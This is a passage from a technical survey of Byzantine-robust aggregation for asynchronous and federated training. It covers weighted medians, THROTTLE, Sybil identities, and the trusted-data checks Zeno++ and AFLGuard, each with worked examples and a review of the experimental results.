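which is 1.8 at $\lambda=0.2$ and 9 at $\lambda=0.4$. It falls only to 1 as $\lambda$ approaches zero, so they add a trimming step called ω-CTMA (weighted centred trimmed meta-aggregator). The server sorts the vectors by distance from the weighted median, keeps the nearest ones until they hold a share $1-\lambda$ of the weight, and averages those. If the last vector would exceed that share, the server counts only part of its weight.

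Take five workers with a single parameter:

| Worker | Updates sent | Latest value |
|---|---|---|
| A, honest | 40 | 1.0 |
| B, honest | 30 | 1.2 |
| C, D and E, Byzantine | 10 each | -5 each |

The ordinary median is -5 because three of the five workers are Byzantine, but they hold only 30% of the weight, so the weighted median is 1.0. With $\lambda=0.3$, the true Byzantine share, ω-CTMA keeps A and B in full and returns 1.09, the weighted honest mean. With $\lambda=0.4$, it keeps only 20 of B's 30 units of weight and returns 1.07. With $\lambda=0.2$, it keeps A and B in full plus 10 units of weight from the Byzantine workers, and returns 0.33. In this example, overestimating the Byzantine share by 0.1 therefore shifts the result much less than underestimating it by 0.1.

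Dahan and Levy prove that trimming gives a constant of $60\lambda(1+c_\lambda)$, where $c_\lambda$ is the constant for the median it starts from. This is proportional to $\lambda$ when $\lambda$ is small, as intended. But at $\lambda=0.2$ it is about 33, compared with 1.8 for the median alone, and it is smaller than the median's constant only when $\lambda$ is below about 0.8%. The proof shows how the error scales with $\lambda$, but experiments are needed to show whether trimming helps at realistic values of $\lambda$.

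Weighting by count is harmful when the Byzantine workers are the fast ones. If four honest workers have each sent 10 updates and one Byzantine worker has sent 60, the weighted median is whatever the Byzantine worker sends. With an ordinary median, the four honest workers would outweigh it four to one. The count also includes updates from before a fault began. If a machine has sent 60% of the updates correctly and its chip then fails, its first corrupted vector carries 60% of the weight.

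### Why a worker with more updates deserves more weight

With ordinary SGD, a worker's latest gradient is no more accurate after a thousand updates than after one, so the number of updates would be a poor reason to give that worker more weight. Dahan and Levy therefore combine weighting by update count with Levy's 2023 double-momentum method, which makes each worker's vector more accurate with every update.

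One of the two forms of momentum is on the server, which keeps two versions of the model. It applies each aggregated vector $\hat d_t$ to a model $w$, and sends workers a running average $x$ that gives recent versions of $w$ more weight:

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\,t\,\hat d_t,\qquad x_{t+1}=\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{t+1}k\,w_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{t+1}k}.$$

The server also keeps $w$ inside a region of diameter $D$, so one update can move the average by at most $2D/(t+2)$. After 1,000 updates, a gradient that is 24 updates old comes from a model at most about $0.05D$ away from the current one. Delay therefore matters less as training continues.

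The other form of momentum is on the workers. It is the variance-reduced momentum described earlier, with a coefficient that rises with the worker's count. If $g$ and $\tilde g$ are the gradients of one new sample at the model the worker has just received and at the one before, the update is

$$d_i\leftarrow g+\left(1-\frac{1}{s_i}\right)(d_i-\tilde g).$$

Suppose the model has barely moved, so that $g$ and $\tilde g$ contain the same sampling noise $\nu$. If $\varepsilon$ is the error of the worker's vector, the update gives

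$$\varepsilon_{\text{new}}=\left(1-\frac{1}{s_i}\right)\varepsilon_{\text{old}}+\frac{1}{s_i}\,\nu.$$

This is the formula for a running average, so the error is the average of all the noise the worker has drawn, and its variance is $\sigma^2/s_i$. With ordinary momentum at a coefficient of 0.9, the variance stays near $\sigma^2/19$ however long the worker runs.

The standard way to combine measurements of unequal precision is to weight each by the inverse of its variance. Here that means weighting each worker's vector by the number of updates the worker has sent, because the variance is inversely proportional to that number. If one honest worker has sent 100 updates and another has sent one, an equal average of their vectors has a variance of about $0.25\sigma^2$, and the weighted average has a variance of about $0.01\sigma^2$. In general, the weighted mean of the honest workers' vectors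 has an expected squared error of at most $\tilde\sigma^2/t_H$, where $t_H$ is the total number of honest updates. The constant $\tilde\sigma^2$ is larger than $\sigma^2$ because the model moves between a worker's updates, and the constant grows with the square of $K$, the limit on how much a worker's delay can vary.

### The guarantee and its price

For a convex loss, Dahan and Levy prove that the expected gap between the final loss and the minimum is, up to a constant, at most

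$$\frac{G_*D+LD^2\,\bar\tau\sqrt{1+c_\lambda}}{T}+\frac{D\,\tilde\sigma\sqrt{1+c_\lambda n}}{\sqrt T}$$

after $T$ updates. Here $G_*$ is the length of the gradient at the best model, and $\bar\tau$ is the average, over the run, of the largest delay at each update. Both terms go to zero, so there is no error floor, and neither depends on the number of parameters. This was the first optimal rate for asynchronous training with Byzantine workers.

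The Byzantine workers still slow training. With 25 workers and $\lambda=0.2$, trimming gives a $c_\lambda$ of about 0.36 if we leave out its large constant, so $1+c_\lambda n$ is 9.9. Once the second term dominates, training needs about ten times as many updates as it would without Byzantine workers.

Besides the earlier assumptions about delay, the theorem requires the Byzantine share of updates to stay below half throughout the run. It also requires a convex loss, which neural networks don't have.

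The method needs a lot of memory and computation for large models. With 25 workers and a billion 32-bit parameters, the stored vectors take up 100 gigabytes, and the server aggregates all 25 vectors each time a new one arrives. A synchronous server aggregates once for every 25 gradients, so this server does 25 times as much aggregation per gradient. Each worker also does twice the usual computation.

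### Tests of weighted aggregation on CIFAR-10

Dahan and Levy trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 and averaged the results of three runs. In one experiment, eight of the 17 workers were Byzantine. Speeds were very uneven because, within the Byzantine and honest groups, a worker's chance of sending the next update was proportional to the square of its ID number. Byzantine workers supplied 30% of updates when they trained on false labels and 40% when they reversed the sign of their vectors. Weighted medians gave higher accuracy than unweighted ones under both attacks.

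This comparison favoured weighting, because 47% of the workers were Byzantine but they supplied at most 40% of the updates. In other tests, on handwritten digits, one of the nine workers was Byzantine and very fast, and it supplied up to 40% of the updates. An unweighted median would have had eight honest workers against one Byzantine worker there, but Dahan and Levy compared weighted and unweighted medians only with eight Byzantine workers out of 17.

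In experiments on CIFAR-10 with nine workers, one or three of them Byzantine, trimming could improve both weighted medians. With four Byzantine workers out of nine, double momentum was about as accurate as ordinary momentum, and SGD without momentum was generally worse. However, the experiments replaced the factor $1/s_i$ with a constant of 0.25, which makes the variance of a worker's noise level off at about a seventh of its original value instead of continuing to fall. The results therefore support using momentum and weights, but the experiments do not test the mechanism behind the theorem.

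### THROTTLE: shrinking repeated updates

THROTTLE divides training into rounds. Within a round, the server multiplies a worker's first gradient by $1/n$, its second by $1/q$, its third by $1/q^2$, and so on, where the engineer chooses $q > 1$. The round ends when every worker has reported at least once. The server then sends the current model to all workers, which abandon any gradient they are still computing. The weights start again from $1/n$ in the next round.

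Take the three workers from the first section, with the loss $x^2/2$, a learning rate of 0.5 and a starting point of 8. With $q=2$ and no clipping, the first round is:

| Time (s) | Worker | Gradient | Weight | Model after update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | 8 | 1/3 | 6.67 |
| 4 | A | 6.67 | 1/2 | 5.00 |
| 5 | B | 8 | 1/3 | 3.67 |
| 6 | A | 5 | 1/4 | 3.04 |
| 7 | C | 8 | 1/3 | 1.71 |

At the seventh second the model is at 1.71, much closer to the minimum at 0 than it was at the same time under ordinary asynchronous training (-7) or synchronous training (4). A loses one second of work to the restart, and B loses two.

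The server also has to limit the effect of wrong gradients as they arrive. It applies centred clipping to each worker's first gradient, using an anchor from the previous round, because this method can process inputs one at a time. Otsuka and colleagues prove that a server averaging separately processed gradients needs some such reference. Suppose it had none and averaged $f(v_i)$ for some function $f$. If all workers but one are honest and send $a$, the strict definition of robustness requires the output to be $a$, whatever the last worker sends. If the last worker also sends $a$, the output is $f(a)$, so $f(a)=a$. Since $a$ could be any vector, the rule is the plain mean, which one worker can move anywhere. For repeated gradients, the server only shortens those that exceed a maximum length.

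### How much influence one worker can have

However many gradients a worker sends in a round, its total weight stays below

$$\frac1n+\frac1q+\frac1{q^2}+\dots=\frac1n+\frac{1}{q-1}.$$

For 25 workers, five of them Byzantine, this gives:

| $q$ | Limit per worker | Limit for five Byzantine workers | Least total for 20 honest workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 10.04 | 50.2 | 0.8 |
| 1.5 | 2.04 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
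| 11 | 0.14 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The last column assumes that each honest worker reports only once before the round ends. To keep $f$ Byzantine workers below the honest total even then, the engineer needs

$$q>1+\frac{nf}{n-2f},$$

or about 9.3 in this case. That leaves little use for the extra gradients from fast honest workers.

THROTTLE limits the advantage of fast workers but does not remove it. When $q$ is smaller than $n$, a worker's second gradient counts for more than its first. With $q=1.5$ and 25 workers, a worker's successive gradients have weights 0.04, 0.67, 0.44, 0.30 and so on, so a worker that reports twice has about 18 times the weight of one that reports once.

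### When the guarantee is too weak to help

Otsuka and colleagues do not require a convex loss or any limit on the Byzantine share of updates. They assume that workers share the same data and that no honest gradient is longer than $G$. Their bound on the squared gradient contains terms that shrink with more training and one part that need not:

$$\left(c\,\delta\sigma^2+\frac{G^2|B|^2}{(q-1)^2}\right)\theta_T.$$

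Here $|B|$ is the number of Byzantine workers and $\delta$ is their share of all workers. The factor $\theta_T$ is the number of rounds divided by the total weight of the updates, where each round's first gradients together have weight 1. It is 1 if every worker reports once per round, and smaller if workers send many repeats.

With five Byzantine workers and $q=1.5$, the second term in the brackets is $100G^2$. The squared gradient is at most $G^2$, so the bound is useful only if $\theta_T$ is below 0.01. With 25 workers, $\theta_T$ is at least 1/49, because at least one worker has reported only once when a round ends and the other 24 can each add a weight of at most 2 through repeats. The second term therefore contributes at least $2G^2$ to the bound.

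The proof also multiplies this term by 34, so for 25 workers the bound could be informative only with $q$ above about 20, where THROTTLE is almost synchronous. Otsuka and colleagues point out that the term remains even when workers compute exact gradients, so momentum alone cannot remove it. As $q$ grows without limit, their bound becomes the usual one for synchronous robust training. Without Byzantine workers, it approaches the usual bound for asynchronous SGD as $q$ nears 1. The theorem is therefore most informative at these two extremes, but their experiments set $q$ to 1.1 and 1.5 with Byzantine workers present.

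### How THROTTLE performs under flooding

Otsuka and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits with five Byzantine workers. The main text gives the total as 25 workers, but the appendix gives it as 20. In the flooding tests, Byzantine workers sent vectors of length 10, either always in the same direction or in a new random direction each time. They sent between 33% and 94% of all updates, across four rates. THROTTLE stayed accurate at every rate, while several other methods lost much of their accuracy. THROTTLE also did better than Dahan and Levy's method with a geometric median under both kinds of flooding. At three of the four rates, Byzantine workers sent 60% or more of the updates, which is beyond what Dahan and Levy's theorem allows.

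Differences in speed among the honest workers may explain why THROTTLE did so much better than its guarantee. Suppose, as in the appendix, that 15 honest workers have speeds from 1 to 15 and a round lasts until the slowest has reported once. The others have sent between 2 and 15 gradients by then, and with $q=1.5$ most are close to their own limit. Together the honest workers have a weight of about 25, against at most 10.25 for the five Byzantine workers. Even if the Byzantine workers send 94% of the updates, they have less than 30% of the total weight.

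If the honest workers all ran at the same speed, they might each report only once, with a total weight of 0.75. The Byzantine workers could then have over 90% of the influence. THROTTLE may therefore be most vulnerable to flooding on a cluster of identical machines, which these tests did not cover.

In the test against the *Fall of Empires* attack, every third update was Byzantine and equal to -6 times the average of the latest honest updates. THROTTLE reached only about 60% accuracy, while BASGDm reached 96% and Dahan and Levy's method with a geometric median reached 94%. Dahan and Levy used a factor of -0.1 in their own tests, so the two papers' results for this attack are not comparable.

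The clipping limits may explain the failure. The server limited repeated gradients to a length of 1, and its clipping radius of 100 for first gradients was probably too large to matter. If honest gradients have length 0.2, the malicious ones have length 1.2, which the server cuts to 1. Ignoring noise and differences in weight, two honest gradients and one malicious one add up to $0.2+0.2-1=-0.6$, so the sum points the wrong way. This happens whenever honest gradients are shorter than 0.5, as they may well be late in training. A lower limit would help, and Otsuka and colleagues also suggest tuning the clipping radius.

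### A gain without attackers

THROTTLE can also speed up training when every worker is honest. In the 400-parameter least-squares experiment mentioned earlier, Otsuka and colleagues allowed each method 32,000 gradients, including any it discarded, and tuned every learning rate separately.

| Method | Loss above the minimum, in millionths |
|---|---|
| Synchronous SGD | 3,460 |
| Asynchronous SGD | 137 |
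| THROTTLE, $q=1.1$ | 7.1 |
| THROTTLE, $q=1.5$ | 2.6 |
| Dahan and Levy's method | 18,200 |

They attribute the gain to higher learning rates. The best rate for asynchronous SGD was 0.5, while THROTTLE could use 1.6 and 3.2. The results do not show which value of $q$ is better, because the three runs with $q=1.1$ varied by about as much as their average. Results on a small convex problem also give little indication of how large the gain would be on a neural network.

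In another run, one worker paused after each gradient for 100 times as long as the gradient had taken to compute. This made little difference to THROTTLE's progress per gradient. But the worker was only a mild straggler, since it still supplied 1.7% of the updates and an equal share would have been 2.5%.

### What one silent worker does to THROTTLE

None of these experiments included a worker that stopped reporting. If one worker never reports, the round never ends and the weights never reset, so the weight given to every other worker's gradients shrinks towards zero with each repeat. With $q=1.5$, a worker's first 12 repeats account for 99% of the total weight its repeats can receive, and its twentieth repeat has a weight of 0.0003. Reaching 99% takes two repeats with $q=11$ and 49 with $q=1.1$.

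Gradients keep arriving, but the model practically stops moving. A crash can cause this, and so can an attacker who controls one worker and sends nothing. THROTTLE is vulnerable to this because of the way it protects against flooding. Dahan and Levy's method keeps updating the model in the same situation. The silent worker's last vector stays in storage, but its share of the weight falls as the others send more, from 4% to 2% once the total number of updates has doubled.

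An engineer could add a deadline to THROTTLE and remove any worker that misses it, but a Byzantine worker could still report just before each deadline. If honest workers need 2 seconds per gradient and the deadline is 60 seconds, each honest worker sends 30 gradients per round. With $q=1.5$, the last 17 together carry less than 1% of the weight for repeats. The deadline should therefore be short enough that honest workers don't spend most of the round on gradients with almost no effect.

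### Creating many false identities

An attacker can get around a limit on each worker by posing as many workers. With $q=11$, five Byzantine workers have a total weight of at most 0.7, and 20 honest ones have at least 0.8. If the attacker registers 20 more names, its maximum total weight rises to about 3.1 and the honest workers' minimum falls to 0.44. Each false worker can also delay a round by staying silent. *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (2024) calls the use of false identities for denial of service "training inflation".

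In Dahan and Levy's method, splitting the same number of updates among more names does not increase their total weight. But an attacker can use false names to get around any cap per name that the server uses to keep the Byzantine share of updates below half.

A server could require each identity to prove that it has its own computer. Douceur analyses a test in which the server sends a random number $y$ and asks for values $x$ and $z$ such that a hash of the three ends in a set number of zeros. Finding these values takes many attempts, but the server can check them by computing a single hash. The puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest machine, so an attacker with 200 times as much computing power as that machine can solve 200 puzzles in the same time and obtain 200 identities.

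The server must also test all identities at once. Otherwise an attacker can use one computer to pass the test under any number of names, one after another. Federated learning can't easily meet this condition, because phones join at different times. Having existing members vouch for new ones does not help either. Douceur shows that once an attacker controls enough accepted names to vouch for a new one, it can add as many as it likes.

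The server can instead look for signs of false identities in the updates. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018) introduced FoolsGold, the similarity test that failed in the hospital experiments described earlier. FoolsGold does not require the number of attackers as an input, but it assumes that their updates resemble each other.

A more reliable solution is to have an authority check who joins. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* proposes a system in which a body such as a licensing board verifies each hospital and signs a credential for it. The server then uses only updates from hospitals with valid credentials. In simulations with ten hospitals and up to 15 false participants, this check rejected every false update, and the model's AUC stayed at about 0.87, the same as without an attack.

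The credentials did not stop a genuine hospital from sending harmful updates. The system averaged updates, weighting each hospital by the number of records it declared, so large hospitals had the most influence. When the two largest trained on reversed labels, the AUC in three runs was 0.81, 0.22 and 0.20. The AUC stayed at 0.89 when the coordinate-wise median replaced the average. Weighting by declared size is also risky because a participant can exaggerate its size, whereas the server can count updates itself.

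Storing the authorisations on a blockchain added about 1% to training time on a local machine. Fees for a ten-hospital round would be about \$28 on the main Ethereum network, or \$0.14 on a cheaper network built on top of it. A consortium that already trusts one server could keep the list of members there instead. Whoever keeps the list also needs to be able to remove members, because a hospital with a valid credential can still stop reporting.

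## Checking gradients against trusted data or with a learned rule

Most of the defences described so far work only if honest workers outnumber or outweigh the Byzantine ones. A server with trusted data, meaning a small set of clean examples, can drop this requirement by comparing each gradient it receives with one it computes from those examples. The server can also use the trusted data to train an aggregation rule instead of fixing one in advance.

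### How Zeno++ tests a gradient

The direct way to check a gradient is to take the step it suggests and see whether the loss on trusted data falls. Xie and colleagues start from this idea. They give a gradient $g$ the score

$$f_s(x)-f_s(x-\gamma g)-\rho\|g\|^2,$$

where $f_s$ is the loss on a random batch of trusted examples, $\gamma$ is the learning rate, and $\rho$ sets a penalty on long gradients. Evaluating the loss for every arrival would take too long, so Zeno++ approximates the fall in loss by $\gamma\langle v,g\rangle$. Here $v$ is the server's own gradient on trusted data, and $\langle v,g\rangle$ is its inner product with $g$.

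When a gradient arrives, the server rescales it to the length of $v$. It then applies the gradient if

$$\gamma\langle v,g\rangle-\rho\|g\|^2\ge-\gamma\varepsilon,$$

where the constant $\varepsilon$ admits gradients that seem to raise the loss slightly. The server recomputes $v$ only when it is idle or after every $k$ updates, so $v$ can be up to $k$ updates old.

Suppose $v=(3,4)$, which has length 5, and take the settings from Xie and colleagues' experiments, $\gamma=0.1$, $\rho=0.002$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$. The server then accepts a gradient if its score is at least -0.01. An honest worker sends (8, 6), which the server rescales to (4, 3). The inner product is $12+12=24$ and the score is $2.4-0.05=2.35$, so the server accepts the gradient. A Byzantine worker sends (-30, -40), which the server rescales to (-3, -4). The score is $-2.5-0.05=-2.55$, so the server rejects it.

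Since $g$ and $v$ have the same length after rescaling, only the angle $\theta$ between them matters. The test is equivalent to

$$\cos\theta\ge\frac{\rho}{\gamma}-\frac{\varepsilon}{\|v\|^2}.$$

In the example the limit is 0.016, so the server accepts any gradient within about 89 degrees of $v$. The limit falls as $v$ gets shorter. Once $v$ is shorter than about 0.31, the limit is below -1 and the server accepts every gradient, even one pointing directly opposite $v$. Each of these gradients moves the model by at most 0.031, so it does little damage, but a fast attacker can send many. Xie and colleagues found that $\varepsilon$ made little difference in their tests. An engineer should still check that $\varepsilon$ is small compared with $\|v\|^2$ late in training.

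### Zeno++ on CIFAR-10

Xie and colleagues set aside 2,500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images as trusted data and divided the rest at random among ten workers. The server refreshed $v$ every ten updates, and workers' gradients had random delays. Without an attack, Zeno++ learned slightly more slowly than ordinary asynchronous SGD.

Byzantine workers then sent -10 times the true gradient. With four of them, Zeno++ was still only slightly slower than asynchronous SGD without an attack. With eight, it slowed further but kept learning, while asynchronous SGD failed.

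Zeno++ rejected about half of the honest gradients, far fewer than the 99% that Kardam rejected in the same experiments. But when eight of the ten workers were Byzantine, losing half of the gradients from the two honest workers left the model with roughly one worker's worth of honest gradients.

A server that has clean data could also ignore the workers and train only on that data. Xie and colleagues tried this with a carefully tuned learning rate, and the resulting model was much worse than the one trained with Zeno++. The workers' images therefore improved the model well beyond what was possible with the 2,500 trusted images alone.

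The experiments are better evidence for Zeno++ than its convergence theorem is. With a learning rate of $1/(LT)$, where $L$ is the smoothness constant, the theorem bounds the average squared gradient after $T$ accepted updates by a multiple of $1/(\alpha\sqrt T)$. It also requires $\rho\ge\alpha\sqrt\gamma\,V_1/V_2$, where $V_1$ and $V_2$ are upper and lower limits on the squared length of $v$ and $\alpha$ is a positive constant, so the term $\rho/\gamma$ in the angle test grows with $\sqrt T$. Because no cosine exceeds 1, the server would reject every update in a long enough run. Making $\alpha$ smaller or $\varepsilon$ larger avoids this, but then the bound no longer falls to zero.

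*FLTrust* (2020) uses a similar check in synchronous rounds. With a small trusted dataset, it trained models as good as those plain averaging produced without an attack, even when a large share of workers were malicious.

### AFLGuard's distance test

Zeno++ tests a gradient's direction and corrects its length. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *AFLGuard*, test both at once. Their server accepts a gradient, without rescaling it, if

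$$\|g-v\|\le\lambda\|v\|.$$

With $v=(3,4)$ and $\lambda=1.5$, the gradient may be at most 7.5 away from $v$. The two tests disagree on several gradients:

| Gradient received | Zeno++ score | Zeno++ | Distance from $v$ | AFLGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 6) | 2.35 | Accepted | 5.4 | Accepted |
| (-30, -40) | -2.55 | Rejected | 55 | Rejected |
| (30, 40), right direction but ten times too long | 2.45 | Accepted after rescaling | 45 | Rejected |
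| (4, -3), at right angles to $v$ | -0.05 | Rejected | 7.1 | Accepted |
| (-1.2, -1.6), reversed but short | -2.55 | Rejected | 7.0 | Accepted |

The last row shows a weakness. If $\lambda$ is above 1, AFLGuard accepts an exactly reversed gradient up to $\lambda-1$ times as long as $v$. With $\lambda=1.5$, if every honest worker sends $v$ and every Byzantine worker sends $-0.5v$, the model still moves the right way on average as long as less than two thirds of the updates are Byzantine. With $\lambda=1.8$, Byzantine workers can send $-0.8v$, and the limit drops to 56%. Fang and colleagues used these two values of $\lambda$ and tested up to 45% malicious workers. Flooding could push the share of Byzantine updates above either limit, so the server still needs to cap how often each worker can send.

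Fang and colleagues prove that the final model stays close to the best one however many workers are malicious, provided $\lambda$ is below 1. For linear regression, the bound's constants also require more than a thousand trusted examples per parameter, but the experiments used only 100 in total. The theorem therefore does not explain how well AFLGuard performed in practice.

On CIFAR-10, with 40 workers that held differing data, 20% of them malicious, the test error rates were:

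| Attack | Asynchronous SGD | Kardam | BASGD | Zeno++ | AFLGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 29% | 47% | 41% | 26% |
| False labels | 40% | 52% | 54% | 53% | 34% |
| Gaussian noise | 88% | 63% | 81% | 52% | 33% |
| Reversed and enlarged gradients | 90% | 90% | 90% | 60% | 30% |
| Attack designed against AFLGuard | 90% | 90% | 90% | 82% | 36% |

Fang and colleagues ran a simplified Zeno++ that accepts any gradient with a positive cosine, so the table may understate how well the full method performs. Half of the trusted examples came from a single class, which hurts Zeno++ more than AFLGuard.

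On handwritten digits, AFLGuard had an error of 7% under every attack, compared with 21% for a model trained only on the 100 trusted examples. Worker delays of up to 50 updates made almost no difference. AFLGuard also stayed accurate when $v$ was up to 200 updates old, while Zeno++ withstood the strongest attack only up to 80 updates.

### When trusted data are unlike the workers' data

Suppose a server's clean examples are all in Portuguese, and some phones hold Finnish messages. If the gradient on Finnish text is more than 90 degrees from $v$, Zeno++ will usually reject it. The model learns nothing from the rejected gradients, even if many honest users' phones send them.

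Fang and colleagues measured the effect on handwritten digits by changing how many of the 100 trusted examples showed one particular digit. Without any attack, the error rates were:

| Share of trusted examples showing one digit | Zeno++ | AFLGuard |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (balanced) | 5% | 5% |
| 50% | 8% | 6% |
| 80% | 55% | 6% |
| 100% | 88% | 11% |

AFLGuard tolerates skewed data because a $\lambda$ of 1.5 admits gradients at right angles to $v$. This setting also admits short reversed gradients, so the engineer has to balance the risk of rejecting honest gradients against the risk of accepting malicious ones. Fang and colleagues chose $\lambda$ using another 200 clean examples that matched the workers' data, which an operator with skewed trusted data may not have.

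A low overall error can also hide a model's failure on a minority group. A model that misreads every image of one of the ten digits and hardly any others would have an overall error of about 11%, so an engineer should measure the error for each group separately.

*GuardFed* (2025) reports that, in tests on census records, accuracy and a measure of fairness between groups both improved as the server's trusted data grew from 1% to 10% of the whole dataset.

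### Training a rule on simulated attacks

A fixed rule such as the median targets the same kind of outlier in every task. Wan and Chen (2021), in *Robust Federated Learning with Attack-Adaptive Aggregation*, instead train a neural network to recognise malicious updates. For each attack, the server uses data it holds to simulate federated training three times, with both honest workers and attackers. It records each update and whether that update was malicious. The server then trains the network on two of the runs and checks it on the third.

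The network uses attention, a method for weighting inputs by their relevance. It starts from the coordinate-wise median of the updates. Two small networks convert this estimate and each worker's update into shorter vectors, and the cosine between them is the worker's score $s_i$. With $n$ workers, the weights are

$$w_i=\frac{e^{10s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{10s_j}}.$$

The server sets any weight below $0.5/n$ to zero and uses the weighted sum of the updates as the new estimate. It can repeat these steps, though one pass is usually enough to reject attackers. Training adjusts the two networks so that the result is close to the mean of the honest updates.

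Suppose that five of ten workers are honest and score 1, a sixth honest worker with unusual data scores 0.8, and four attackers score -1. The attackers' weights are practically zero. But the sixth honest worker's weight is only 0.026, below the cutoff of 0.05, so the server discards that update too.

Wan and Chen tested the rule on CIFAR-10 with ten workers, some of which tried to plant a backdoor. The backdoor worked on 7% of the altered images with one attacker and 13% with four, compared with 40% and 90% for the coordinate-wise median. Accuracy on normal images was about 68% to 70%, close to that of plain averaging.

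They also tested the rule against attacks that were absent from its training:

| Attacks in the training runs | Backdoor success, one attacker | Backdoor success, four attackers | Accuracy under reversed updates, one attacker | Accuracy under reversed updates, four attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor only | 7% | 13% | 70% | 60% |
| Reversed updates only | 9% | 34% | 71% | 67% |
| Both | 8% | 38% | 71% | 45% |

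The choice of training attack hardly mattered with one attacker, but with four, the rule was weaker against an attack it had not been trained on. Training on both attacks gave the worst results. Wan and Chen suggest that this made the network reject updates less readily. When they changed the position and spacing of the backdoor pattern, the rule still worked against one or two attackers but not against three or four.

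*Towards Understanding Quality Challenges of the Federated Learning for Neural Networks* (2022) sees the need to collect updates and train the rule before using it as the rule's main drawback. Later work has tried other kinds of network. *FLGuard* (2024) uses several models trained by contrastive learning, which teaches a network to separate similar inputs from dissimilar ones. It was the most accurate method in 41 of 54 tests with differing data.

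### Adjusting the weights during training

The server can also learn the weights while it trains the model, without simulating attacks first. Das and Sen (2026), in *Dynamic Meta-Layer Aggregation for Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, start with equal weights. In each round the server combines the workers' updates, measures the loss on trusted data, and calculates how a small increase in each weight would change that loss. It lowers the weights whose increase would raise the loss, raises those whose increase would reduce it, and rescales them all to add up to 1. The change in each worker's weight depends on an inner product between that worker's update and the server's own gradient. Zeno++ uses a similar inner product to decide whether to accept a single update, but here the effect builds up over many rounds.

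Das and Sen had malicious workers replace each label with the next one. On handwritten digits, accuracy was 98.8% when 20% of the workers were malicious and 97.8% when 90% were. They compared their method with plain averaging, the geometric median and FoolsGold, none of which uses trusted data. A constant attack by the same workers also favors a method that learns over time which workers to trust. The server updates each worker's weight only after using it. When a reliable machine fails, its first corrupted update therefore enters at full weight, so the server still has to limit the length of updates.

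Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, do without trusted data. Their method, FedLAW, chooses the model $x$ and the weights $w_i$ together to minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i f_i(x),$$

where $f_i$ is worker $i$'s loss. The weights add up to 1, none may exceed a set maximum, and at most a set number can be above zero. For each update, the server collects gradients, takes a trial step and sends the trial model back to the workers. They reply with their losses and gradients at that model. A worker gains weight if its first gradient agrees with the weighted average of the new ones, and loses weight if it reports a high loss.

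The method gives more weight to workers that report low losses, so a Byzantine worker can exploit it by reporting a loss of zero. Parsa and colleagues prove a separate guarantee for the case where workers report false losses. An honest worker will still tend to lose weight if the model fits its data badly, unless its gradient agrees strongly with the others.

In tests with 200 workers, 40% of them malicious, FedLAW reached 70.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when attackers used false labels, compared with 62.2% for Bulyan, the next best method. Its lead was about three points when attackers reversed their gradients and the data differed more between workers. Against the *A Little Is Enough* attack, it did about as well as the best fixed rules.

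The weights usually settled within the first 20 rounds. In the theory, the steps that adjust them also shrink towards zero, so a worker that turns malicious or breaks down late in training may keep most of its weight. Each update needs two exchanges with the workers. In the earlier example of 100 workers with exponential delays, waiting for all of them twice would take about 12.4 seconds instead of 6.2. Parsa and colleagues say that FedLAW needs fewer updates, and they report higher accuracy for the same number of exchanges.

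Wan and Chen, Das and Sen, and Parsa and colleagues all tested synchronous training without delays. Their results are weak evidence about asynchronous training, where an honest gradient may point the wrong way because it is old, as worker C's did in the first section. An engineer could add delays to Wan and Chen's simulated runs, but would have to test whether the rule still works when delays are longer than the simulated ones.

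### Privacy, cost and poisoned trusted data

*Asynchronous Byzantine Federated Learning* objects on privacy grounds to keeping a dataset on the server. Fang and colleagues reply that the data need not come from users. For a phone keyboard, Google could collect examples from its own employees. This avoids taking users' messages, but employees may write differently from the public. Xie and colleagues suggest using a trusted third party, or trusted workers that upload data with added noise.

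Other methods need no trusted data. Catalyst, the method in *Asynchronous Byzantine Federated Learning*, groups similar updates into clusters, but it requires at least $2f+1$ workers to tolerate $f$ Byzantine ones. FAR-SIGN, from Paul and colleagues, relies on honest workers outweighing the others. *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* (2025) has the server add synthetic updates to the workers' updates before it applies the median or trimmed mean. An operator who expects most workers to be Byzantine has fewer options, because without trusted data the server has no independent evidence of which group of workers is right.

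The server's computing load is modest in a small system. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, the server computed one gradient for every ten updates. At that rate, a server no faster than a worker could keep up with about ten workers if it accepted all their gradients. For larger systems, Xie and colleagues suggest refreshing $v$ once every $n$ updates, where $n$ is the number of workers. With 1,000 workers, $v$ could then be 1,000 updates old, five times the longest delay that Fang and colleagues tested.

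Poisoned trusted data are more dangerous than a poisoned worker, because the server uses them to check every worker. If an attacker could reverse $v$, Zeno++ would reject correct gradients and accept reversed ones. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that AFLGuard may fail if its trusted data are poisoned. In a batch of 100, a single example whose gradient is 100 times as long as the others' can shift $v$ as much as all the rest combined, so the server should limit the length of each example's gradient before averaging. Collecting more trusted data to represent minorities makes poisoning harder to rule out, because a person can check 100 images by hand but not a tenth of a large dataset.

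## What is lost when late or missing updates are discarded

If a server's trusted data leave out a group of users, the server can end up rejecting that group's updates. Deadlines, delay thresholds and robust rules can exclude a group even without trusted data, because the workers whose updates they discard often have something in common, such as an old phone or an unusual language. An attacker can also make honest updates go missing.

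### When a missing update biases the model

Suppose 70% of workers have the loss $x^2/2$, which is lowest at 0. The other 30% have slower machines and the loss $(x-1)^2/2$, which is lowest at 1. The average loss over all workers is lowest at 0.3. With a small learning rate, the model settles where the gradients the server uses cancel out.

| Which updates count | Model settles at | Loss for each fast worker | Loss for each slow worker |
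|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 0.30 | 0.045 | 0.245 |
| A random half from every worker | 0.30 | 0.045 | 0.245 |
| All from fast workers, half from slow ones | 0.18 | 0.016 | 0.339 |
| The same, with each slow update at half weight | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.408 |
| Only those from fast workers | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |

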